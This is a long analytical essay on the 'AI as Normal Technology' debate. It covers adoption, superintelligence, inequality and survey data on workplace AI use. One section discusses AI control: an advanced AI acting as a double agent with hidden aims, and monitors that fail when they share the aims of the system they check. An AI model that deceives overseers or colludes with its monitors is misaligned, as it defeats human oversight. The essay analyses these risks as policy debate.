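In the summer of 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disagrees with them mainly because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which estimates of what AI cannot do would become worthless. The reply also disputes six of their claims, and several of its arguments would still matter if that prediction proved wrong.

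The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the spread of AI among the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool had to hold meetings, pay the supplier millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Alexander, who is a doctor, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking whether they have missed anything. The group argues that AI spreads this way because it is general and in some respects similar to a person, so a lawyer can consult it as he would a paralegal.

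This is a good objection to the essay's evidence, because the survey of predictive tools covered decisions that institutions make and could not detect what individual employees do on their own. The objection is weaker against the essay's conclusion about high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that surveys of doctors count harmless uses such as transcribing notes, and that only about 12% of doctors in one 2024 survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The 76% and 12% figures are so far apart that they must measure different things. With either kind of use, the doctor is still responsible for the decision.

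The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument. In its scenario, the average speed of adoption hardly matters because the most important users are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so few of the essay's speed limits apply inside them. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, over a year earlier than the scenario had predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor have no answer on military adoption because they exclude military AI, and that exclusion is hard to maintain when the military buys its most advanced AI from civilian companies.

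But rapid adoption in three places transforms the rest of the economy only if the AI built there can remove obstacles elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to do this, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Someone who doubts that better AI can overcome institutional obstacles has no reason to accept that prediction.

### How long it takes to learn to drive

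Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that safety limits how quickly AI can learn in the real world. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so any natural limit on how fast something can learn to drive must be very high. The group thinks self-driving cars took two decades because AI needs far more examples than people do, and it sees no reason why this should be true of future AI. It applies the same argument to knowledge of society, since a system that learned efficiently might learn a great deal from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day.

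This comparison leaves out that teenagers start their lessons after about sixteen years of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Still, the reply shows that part of the supposed speed limit is a technical weakness that better AI could remove.

This reply rebuts the claim that AI must learn slowly, but faster learning would leave the cost and duration of real-world trials largely unchanged. A car that learned to drive in twenty hours would still have to be proven safe, which takes an enormous amount of driving because fatal crashes are rare. Societies accept a short driving test from a teenager because they have a century of experience with human drivers, but they have no such experience with a new machine. Efficient learning also cannot show in a week what a drug does to patients over five years, and millions of conversations cannot reveal the effects of an economic policy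 that no country has tried.

"AI as Normal Technology" suggests that the automation of AI research will be gradual. The AI Futures Project's objection to this is more successful. It agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but growth can be very fast without one. It compares the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

### Mozart and the tree shrew

The AI Futures Project defends the idea of superintelligence with a parody by Ben Garfinkel and others. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) uses the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. One objection is that size is not well defined, because a long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure. But a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even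 though nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Einstein, and anyone who ignored the difference between Mozart and the shrew would make bad predictions about both.

This answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale, since large differences can be obvious without one. The parody also mocks the essay's other argument, which compares AI with people who use AI. A person standing on top of a train is, in a sense, larger than the train. If the train's height counts as the person's own, no train can be larger than its passenger, but counting it that way doesn't help the passenger stop the train.

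There is also disagreement about whether superintelligence is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance keeps even the best forecasters and persuaders from improving much, and that AI will meet the same limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the present human level. It compares doing so to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. The comparison shows that Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence for where they put the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is far away. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting might be near its maximum.

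The group's more important argument is its fallback, that even if nothing can be much more intelligent than the best humans, the world would still have to deal with AI as capable as Einstein or Machiavelli, working many times faster and in as many copies as anyone wanted. The danger the group describes therefore does not depend on the disputed idea of intelligence far beyond that of humans.

### Spies and spam filters

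The AI Futures Project values the essay's control methods mainly as a way to gain time. It doubts they would work on AI far above human level, and it explains why with a joke about computer security by the computer scientist James Mickens. In the joke, a good password is what someone needs against an ordinary criminal, but someone whose enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, will lose whatever they do. The group compares Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to using a secure web connection, and its own to not giving Mossad a reason to attack.

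Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which parts of their system they can trust. An email provider, for example, doesn't have to consider whether its spam filter is secretly working against users. An intelligence agency can't assume that its own staff are loyal, so it puts great effort into making sure they are. If advanced AI is more like a possible double agent than a spam filter, its loyalty, or alignment, becomes central to security. This is a real difficulty for "AI as Normal Technology", which recommends using some AI systems to check others, because a monitor adds no protection if it shares the hidden aims of the system it watches.

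Intelligence agencies rely on loyalty, but they also limit what each employee can see so that a single traitor can do only so much damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this principle, known as least privilege. The analogy therefore supports using both kinds of protection. It also assumes a hostile opponent with the abilities of a state, and "AI as Normal Technology" disputes that people would ever let AI acquire that much power. The reply gives good reasons to think that control alone would fail if they did.

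### Pandemics, debts and antibiotics

The AI Futures Project considers the category of "speculative" risk incoherent, because forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which the essay treats as non-speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. This objection doesn't quite address the essay's definition, which concerns whether research could show that the true risk is zero, since forecasters can disagree widely even about a risk that everyone knows to be real.

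The group does identify an inconsistency. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will erode social trust, but this risk is also speculative, because nobody knows whether AI will weaken trust or strengthen it.

The other objection is that ignoring speculative risks leads to disaster. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that the world rarely changes so fast and that the frightening forecasts rested on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project argues that "AI as Normal Technology" makes the base-raters' mistake of treating great uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety.

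COVID-19 is a favourable example to choose in hindsight, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions one that would support the opposite conclusion, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. The growthers also had weeks of case counts and a long history of pandemics to work from. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor do not explicitly recommend neglecting speculative risks, as the AI Futures Project admits, and they call for research on those risks and for defences that help in many futures. The objection is a sound warning to readers who might use the word "speculative" as an excuse for neglect, but it is aimed at a claim the essay does not make.

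The last of the six theses is about distant dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for what comes after the world they describe. The AI Futures Project guesses from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they mean 50 to 100 years from now. It argues that even a crisis that far away would justify some preparation now, since people today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less and prescribed fewer antibiotics.

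In all four cases, people already knew of a remedy and put it off. The examples therefore do not refute the essay's argument that nobody can yet know what to prepare for. But that argument is less convincing for AI than for electricity, because people have already described the danger in some detail and researchers can start work on alignment with the systems they have. In practice, the two sides are closer than the reply's heading suggests. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", since both sides want transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It expects to disagree with them when protection against extinction would require sacrifices, such as slower growth.

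### Whether AI belongs with electricity

In 2026, *AI is not normal technology* challenged the comparison with earlier technologies on which the whole essay rests. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and from there that it is normal, though gradual effects establish neither conclusion. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, this is evidence about hospitals and reveals very little about AI. The history of electricity shows that general-purpose technologies take time to reshape economies, but it can't show that AI is one of them. The critique argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do the thinking, while they gave people better ways to carry out what they had already thought of.

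The critique is right that change can be slow without being ordinary. A transformation could take fifty years and still leave people without any work that others would pay them for, which electricity never threatened to do. Always expecting the future to resemble the past would also rule out any change larger than those already seen, yet some past changes were larger than any before them.

Every important technology differs from its predecessors in some way, so anyone disputing a forecast of slow change has to show that the difference removes a particular obstacle. A machine that can think might remove a shortage of programmers or lawyers, which would speed up much of the work, but it would not by itself settle who is liable for a mistake. *AI is not normal technology* concedes much of the economic forecast, including that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting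 the labour market to be recognisable in 2035. It objects mainly to their claims about what AI will eventually mean for people, and much less to those about the coming decade.

### A machine for every job

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to a single question, which is whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, only better. In earlier waves of automation, people who lost one kind of work could move to another. If AI covers the full range of human abilities, it can do the new jobs as well. theahura presents this as a proof by induction:

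1. There is some number of jobs.
2. If AI does a job better than a person, AI will end up doing it.
3. AI can do everything better than a person.

AI then takes the existing jobs. If this creates new jobs, the same premises apply to them, and so on until no jobs are left. The one exception is demand for things made by humans, which theahura compares to the trade in hand-carved souvenirs. Managing other AI systems is one of the jobs on the list, so AI would also take the supervisory work that the essay predicts people will increasingly do. theahura also proposes that a company could get AI to this point by paying people to record themselves doing a task and training its next model on the recordings.

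The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise may not hold. The law may reserve a job for people, as it does for radiologists. AI may also be better at a job without being the cheaper choice. Suppose an hour of computing earns $1,000 when used to design drugs and $50 when used to keep accounts. As long as computing is scarce, its owner will use it to design drugs, and a person can still find work keeping accounts even though AI would do it better. That work might pay badly, and it would disappear if computing became abundant enough for AI to do both. theahura expects something like this, but it depends on chips and electricity as well as on AI's abilities.

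So the range of AI's abilities does not fully determine what happens to jobs. It has even less bearing on whether people can control AI, because a system that can do any job might still follow instructions. But theahura does identify the assumption on which the essay's account of work depends, which is that people will remain better than AI at something that other people will pay for.

### Talking past each other

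Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the six objections one by one. In the September 2025 guide, they say that Alexander mostly talks past them in his reply, because the points he treats as decisive are not the ones they consider decisive. Alexander was surprised that they wrote so little about recursive self-improvement. They replied that it would not lead to superintelligence, since AI cannot overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design. They also think that requests to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already hold the other view. They complain that Alexander's argument about the limits of forecasting, which refers to human evolution on the savanna, ignores their rejection of biological limits.

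That last complaint is fair, but the general diagnosis explains less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their own footnote about self-improvement makes it at least a partial crux for them too, meaning a claim that would change their minds if it turned out differently. The two sides also directly disagree about whether very capable AI could remove obstacles outside itself, which Alexander's group says it could and Narayanan and Kapoor say it could not. Evidence can also matter to both sides. In the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

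The guide also warns against looking for a middle position, because the two views are different accounts of cause and effect and combining parts of both risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* summarises one attempt at a middle position by the technology writers Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides, who think AI will transform some industries quickly and take decades to reach others.

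That position is consistent, and "AI as Normal Technology" explains why AI would advance faster where mistakes do little harm. A person can also consistently expect slow change in hospitals and very fast change inside AI companies, or accept the essay's economics while doubting its claims about safety, which the guide explicitly allows. It is inconsistent, however, to believe both that better AI will never remove the outside obstacles and that superintelligence will soon remove them. The warning holds for that combination but not for middle positions in general. The chart that Kapoor and Narayanan drew with Bommasani a year later has two axes, so it allows many positions between its corners.

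### What both sides signed

The guide mentioned that a joint statement was in preparation. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Larsen, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and others looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it on November 12, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signing for *AI 2027*.

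The statement in Asterisk has eleven points. On seven of them, the first two of which share a row below, the signatories also record, or clearly imply, a remaining disagreement:

| What both sides signed | Where they still differed |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, but strong AGI in the near future would not be | Whether companies can build strong AGI in a laboratory, or only through long experience in the real world |
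| AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | How much such scores reveal about real work |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or need much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will follow quickly |
| Alignment is unsolved, so people also need other ways to control AI | Whether those other ways would work on strong AGI |
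| A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether automating AI research would cause such a burst |

The other four points are about policy and caused less difficulty. The signatories agree that present AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits. They also agree that governments need more technical experts and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

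The agreement about strong AGI matters most, because it makes the thesis easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which is far more definite than the essay's "decades". The *AI 2027* team accepts that until strong AGI arrives, industries will hand over tasks slowly as they become convinced that AI is reliable, so slow adoption before then is not evidence against their scenario.

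One shared prediction already looks doubtful. The signatories expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. The two sides no longer agree on another prediction, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now give roughly even odds that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is the kind of near-term disagreement that the workshop could not find in 2025. If such AI is in use by the end of 2027, the normal technology view will have failed by a standard that Narayanan and Kapoor signed. If it is not, that will not refute a forecast of even odds, but Lifland and colleagues will have had to move their dates back again.

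## Inequality and concentrated power

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can keep control of AI, it matters a great deal which people control it. A perfectly obedient system does what its owner wants, even if the owner wants to track dissidents or push down wages. Their essay lists many harms of this kind, including entrenched discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, these harms are far more important than the catastrophes that dominate debates about AI safety.

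They reason that such harms can occur without a malfunction or a rogue machine, because people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has. The control methods described earlier offer little protection here. For example, an audit confirming that a scheduling program does what the employer intended won't improve the employer's intentions.

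This ranking depends on how seriously a reader takes the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who thinks that risk is real could accept the whole list and still worry more about extinction. The items also differ in certainty. Some copywriters and translators have already lost their work, but the effect of AI on democracy as a whole is still mostly a forecast.

### The Industrial Revolution as a warning

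The essay's main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and provoked the rise of socialism. The essay also cites *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes most people better off only if it increases the demand for workers instead of just replacing them, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Britain's early textile factories made a few people rich but left workers' incomes almost flat for close to a century. Wages grew later, as new industries created jobs and workers formed unions and won the vote.

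This history makes slow change look less reassuring than it does elsewhere in the essay. A handloom weaver who lost his living in 1820 gained nothing from the higher wages of 1860. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to adapt, but Parliament kept trade unions illegal for most of the first quarter of the nineteenth century. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on governments noticing who is losing and doing something about it.

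### What the authors ask for

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments should strengthen social safety nets, compensate people who lose from automation, and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which it says AI has already harmed. Its proposal for compulsory negotiation between AI companies and news publishers is also meant to protect publishers' income. It describes many existing deals as exploitative because publishers cannot bargain collectively.

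Australia and Canada have tried something similar with social media and search companies. Australia passed a law in 2021 that let the government force Google and Facebook to bargain with publishers, and both companies signed deals to avoid being forced. Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta removed news from its platforms there. Such a law gives publishers leverage only if the company needs their work, and an AI company that has already trained a model on a newspaper's archive may need the newspaper less.

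Narayanan and Kapoor recommend countering concentrated power with competition, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and several regulators instead of one. They think concentration is a bigger problem than accidents, partly because it makes accidents worse. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a single failure could destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

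These proposals partly conflict, because strong competition would lower AI companies' profits and leave less to tax. The essay also uses *Power and Progress* as a precedent, and that book attributes shared prosperity partly to workers' bargaining power. Yet the essay proposes bargaining rights for publishers and, for workers, only a general commitment to equitable labour markets. A safety net supports a clerk after she loses her job, but it gives her no say in how her employer introduces AI.

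### Catastrophe by accumulation

Narayanan and Kapoor compare their change of emphasis to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between two types of catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. An *accumulative* one begins with many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

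The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Universal basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes it would need. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments, busy with their own crises, cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

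Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, whereas they are worried simply about "the current path of capitalism". They say they also differ from Kasirzadeh in considering such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, that is, to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

The first difference is smaller than they suggest. Hackers set off the collapse in the scenario, but much of what makes society fragile enough to collapse comes from companies and governments pursuing ordinary interests. The second difference is more substantial. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the world economy shrank in 2020 and grew again in 2021, because trade and shared science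 also helped countries recover. The scenario shows how a collapse might begin but not why it would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor give no detailed argument that permanent collapse is unlikely.

They also disagree about policy. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear nonproliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they learn, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Kasirzadeh thinks governments can do both. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome the network but not the central control, which they think would itself concentrate power.

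### Watters and the right to refuse

Some critics who also reject predictions of superintelligence still dislike the word "normal". Watters, who writes about education technology, asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and "AI as Normal Technology". The two possible answers are that AI began to work as advertised, which Watters denies, or that people became so used to exaggerated claims that the deception now seems normal.

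Watters also thinks that "normal technology" implies that science and technology inevitably lead to progress. Watters disputes this by citing *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble's study of industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers were never independent agents of progress, because they depended on the approval of companies and the military. In his best-known example, manufacturers could automate machine tools by recording a skilled machinist's movements or by running programs written in an office. Noble thought the second method won partly because it moved control from the workshop to management.

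Narayanan and Kapoor can answer much of this. They reject the idea that technology determines its own path, and their list of harms is largely about power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also denies that "normal" means there is nothing to worry about. The phrase "normal technology" is consistent with their book, which said only that some AI products do not work. Watters quotes that qualification and concedes that the reading may be unfair.

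The objection is stronger on whether a society can refuse AI. Watters insists that people have a choice, while the guide agrees with AI's promoters that it "is not going away" and will not become a niche product like cryptocurrency. Narayanan and Kapoor do leave room for individuals to refuse, observing that declining to use AI has become an active decision and that people decline most of the time. They say less about a school system or a profession that wants to do without AI, and they want governments to help it spread. Yet their own history includes a refusal on this scale. They write that a public backlash in many countries severely limited nuclear power, which they count as a normal technology.

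### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI systems are not developing into agents and that history is a better guide than speculation. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), also published by the Knight Institute, traces talk of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s, whose central idea was the "Singularity", a moment when machines would suddenly transform the human condition. Farrell and Shalizi argue that the nearest thing to a Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and is still under way.

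Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Farrell and Shalizi mainly in treating AI as a tool that people use. Farrell and Shalizi treat it as a *social technology*, a way of reorganising relationships between people, like markets and bureaucracies. Social technologies make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, a census category summarises a household, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. Every summary leaves something out, and the omission can help one group at another's expense.

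Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not need to inspect each load. The owners of grain elevators, where grain was stored, could then buy poor grain cheaply, mix in just enough good grain to reach a higher grade, and sell the mixture for more. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to protest against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect that people harmed by AI may have the same trouble. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, so the models perform worse in rare cases, and the errors fall more heavily on people who are poorly represented in the training data.

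Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the harms of some AI systems will be hard to trace to a product, as with social media. The grain example shows that a group can also lose out when everyone knows which system is responsible, because its members can't easily say what is wrong with the system.

The essay names surveillance and authoritarian rule as risks but doesn't explain how AI would strengthen a dictatorship. Farrell and Shalizi are less sure that it would. Repression stops people from showing discontent, so the state lacks the data it would need to predict unrest. Junior officials who falsify statistics could also learn to falsify the documents given to a language model. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either critics fear or supporters hope. Citizens would still be at risk, because police who misidentify dissidents still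 arrest people.

Farrell and Shalizi also describe how beliefs about AI can lead a government to lose expertise, whatever AI turns out to be able to do. Some enthusiasts picture a government department as a chain of command in which orders get distorted on the way down, and expect AI to carry them out exactly. But officials also have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on one scale, and a better optimiser cannot make that choice for them. A Depression-era jobs programme, for example, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Farrell and Shalizi argue that expectations of AGI nonetheless helped justify the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service. After the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, whether firing experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would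 not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary.

*AI as Social Technology* cites Narayanan with approval and does not attack the word "normal". In his newsletter article *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell says he finds it much easier to reach his position from the normal technology view than from *AI 2027*, but complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. He also quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who sympathises with their argument but worries that "normal" makes AI sound as understandable as earlier technologies.

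The guide replies in part that AI's social effects are unpredictable. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. This answers Zuckerman better than it answers Farrell. Unpredictable effects are a good reason to build flexible institutions, but a legislator still needs to know which groups to watch, and the essay's list is too general to help much.

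### What has happened to workers' share

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

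A separate measure, covering nonfarm businesses, gives a longer view of the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses this measure, and its figure is not comparable with the 49.6%.

| Period | Labour's share of nonfarm business income |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most of the time since 2010 | About 54 to 57% |
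| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The figure for 2000 comes from Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and those for 1960 and the years since 2010 come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026), more than twenty years before ChatGPT.

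The timing limits how much of the decline generative AI can explain. Labour's share fell by 11.1 percentage points between early 2000 and mid-2026. If it was between 54 and 57% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it has fallen by 1.2 to 4.2 points since then. Even if AI caused all of that later decline, it would account for at most about two fifths of the total. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, names the older, usual explanations of automation, globalisation and weaker unions, and much of that automation came before language models.

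AI could also lower workers' share of national income without reducing their pay. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which workers receive $50. A boom in AI chips and data centres then adds $1 in wages and $3 in profits. Workers now receive $51 out of $104, so their share has fallen from 50% to 49% even though their total pay has risen. If employers instead replace staff with AI and keep the savings, the share falls because some workers have lost pay. The national figure looks the same in both cases, but the main remedy in the first is to tax profits, and in the second it is to protect people who lose their jobs.

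The latest drop is sharp. Crosby reports that labour's share fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter, while corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, after rising by $74.4 billion the quarter before. The AI boom may well have contributed, but one quarter of data is not enough to show that it did. Comparing workers' share at firms that adopted AI heavily with the share at similar firms that did not would give better evidence. Layoffs are another test, and they belong with the evidence on how AI is spreading through work.

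### Who holds the power, and what governments have done

Concentration among AI companies also stems partly from older concentration in cloud computing, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominated before the AI boom. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. The large companies had received equity and rights to a share of revenue, and the AI developers had committed to spending much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. These contracts helped the large companies extend their existing power to a new market.

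The market for models is more open than the market for computing, because competition from freely downloadable models limits how much any one developer can charge. Farrell and Shalizi point out that how centralised economic power becomes depends partly on technology. It will be less centralised if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones than if the largest models keep a decisive lead. Even then, data centre owners would earn money from running both small and large models.

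Governments have done little of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend on distribution. The new state laws for frontier developers do not tax AI companies to fund journalism, give publishers bargaining rights or compensate displaced workers. The federal tax and spending law of July 2025 cut health and food assistance. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost the poorest tenth of households an average of about $1,200 a year and leave the richest tenth about $13,600 better off. AI did not cause that law, but a weaker safety net leaves workers more exposed if AI displaces them.

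By this evidence, the United States is not meeting the condition that the essay's optimism depends on. Congress could correct part of this without first determining how much AI has contributed to inequality, because unemployment insurance and health coverage help people who lose their jobs for any reason. A special tax on AI companies needs a more specific justification, such as evidence that their profits come at the expense of the journalists and artists whose work they used to train their models.

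## How fast AI is spreading through work

Bick and colleagues found that 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI by May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024, and that the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. Neither side of the debate seriously disputes such counts. People who expect a rapid transformation take them as proof that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they "completely disagree", and that each side seems to grow more certain as evidence comes in. The dispute is about what to count. User counts include people who ask a chatbot one question a week as well as people who have handed it half their job, though only the second group has changed how work gets done.

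### Deployment and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion from *deployment*, which only makes a new capability available. A company can deploy a better model to hundreds of millions of chatbot users almost at once, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first one, fewer than 1% of users chose a thinking model on any given day.

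This shows that people can have access to a tool without using it. But according to the guide, GPT-5 dramatically raised the use of thinking models by switching to them automatically. Users didn't need years of learning once the product made the choice for them. Some obstacles to diffusion can therefore be removed much faster than a factory can be reorganised.

The guide also criticises a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, far faster than other well-known services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are useful only once other people have joined, so they tend to start slowly. Spotify was initially open by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Pokémon Go and Threads grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, though Threads was later something of a disappointment. Two months is also too short for people to change how they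 work.

These objections are enough to reject the chart, but the guide gives only part of ChatGPT's later growth. It notes that ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users a year later. By August 2025, a month before the guide appeared, OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users, so the slowdown had not lasted.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good explanation of why AI adoption feels faster than they think it is. In the 1990s, people typically heard about the internet, waited for computers to get cheaper, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and bought a slow connection years later. This gradual access gave them time to learn. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias but later decided that was a mistake. They concede that instant access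 has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

### Hours and tasks

Bick and colleagues now run their survey every quarter. The table combines three series from it: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the St. Louis Fed's figures on time saved, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* for computer and mathematical jobs.

| Quarter | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Share of all working hours saved | Hours assisted in computer and mathematical jobs |
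|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% | 15.1% |

AI assisted 6.3% of working hours across all occupations in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% about a year and a half earlier, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. That is two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. In the previous week, 39.2% of workers had used AI, so those users averaged more than six hours. AI saved about 52 minutes a week per worker.

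Dividing the hours saved by the hours assisted gives a saving of about 21 minutes per hour of use. The figure was about the same when the series began, although the models have improved greatly since then. All of the growth in hours saved seems to have come from people using AI more, rather than from saving more time per hour of use. This is what one would expect on the normal technology view.

However, the survey's design may explain part of the result. The top answer for time saved is "more than 4" hours a week, so a programmer whose AI agent did thirty hours of work would give the same answer as one who saved five. The survey also counts only the time people spend actively using AI, so an agent that works unattended overnight adds nothing to the hours assisted. These problems mattered little in 2024 but grow as people delegate longer tasks.

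Since August 2025 Bick and colleagues have also measured AI use in individual tasks. They show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which ones they do and which they regularly use AI for. The first four waves covered nearly 14,000 workers and found adoption that Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have adoption rates above 50%. The highest rate is 61.3%, for reading documents for technical information. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly everyone uses it, but different workers use it for different parts of the job.

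Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, while age, education and sex explained little of the variation among workers. Bick and colleagues suspect that learning to use AI takes effort at first, and that people who have made that effort then find further uses.

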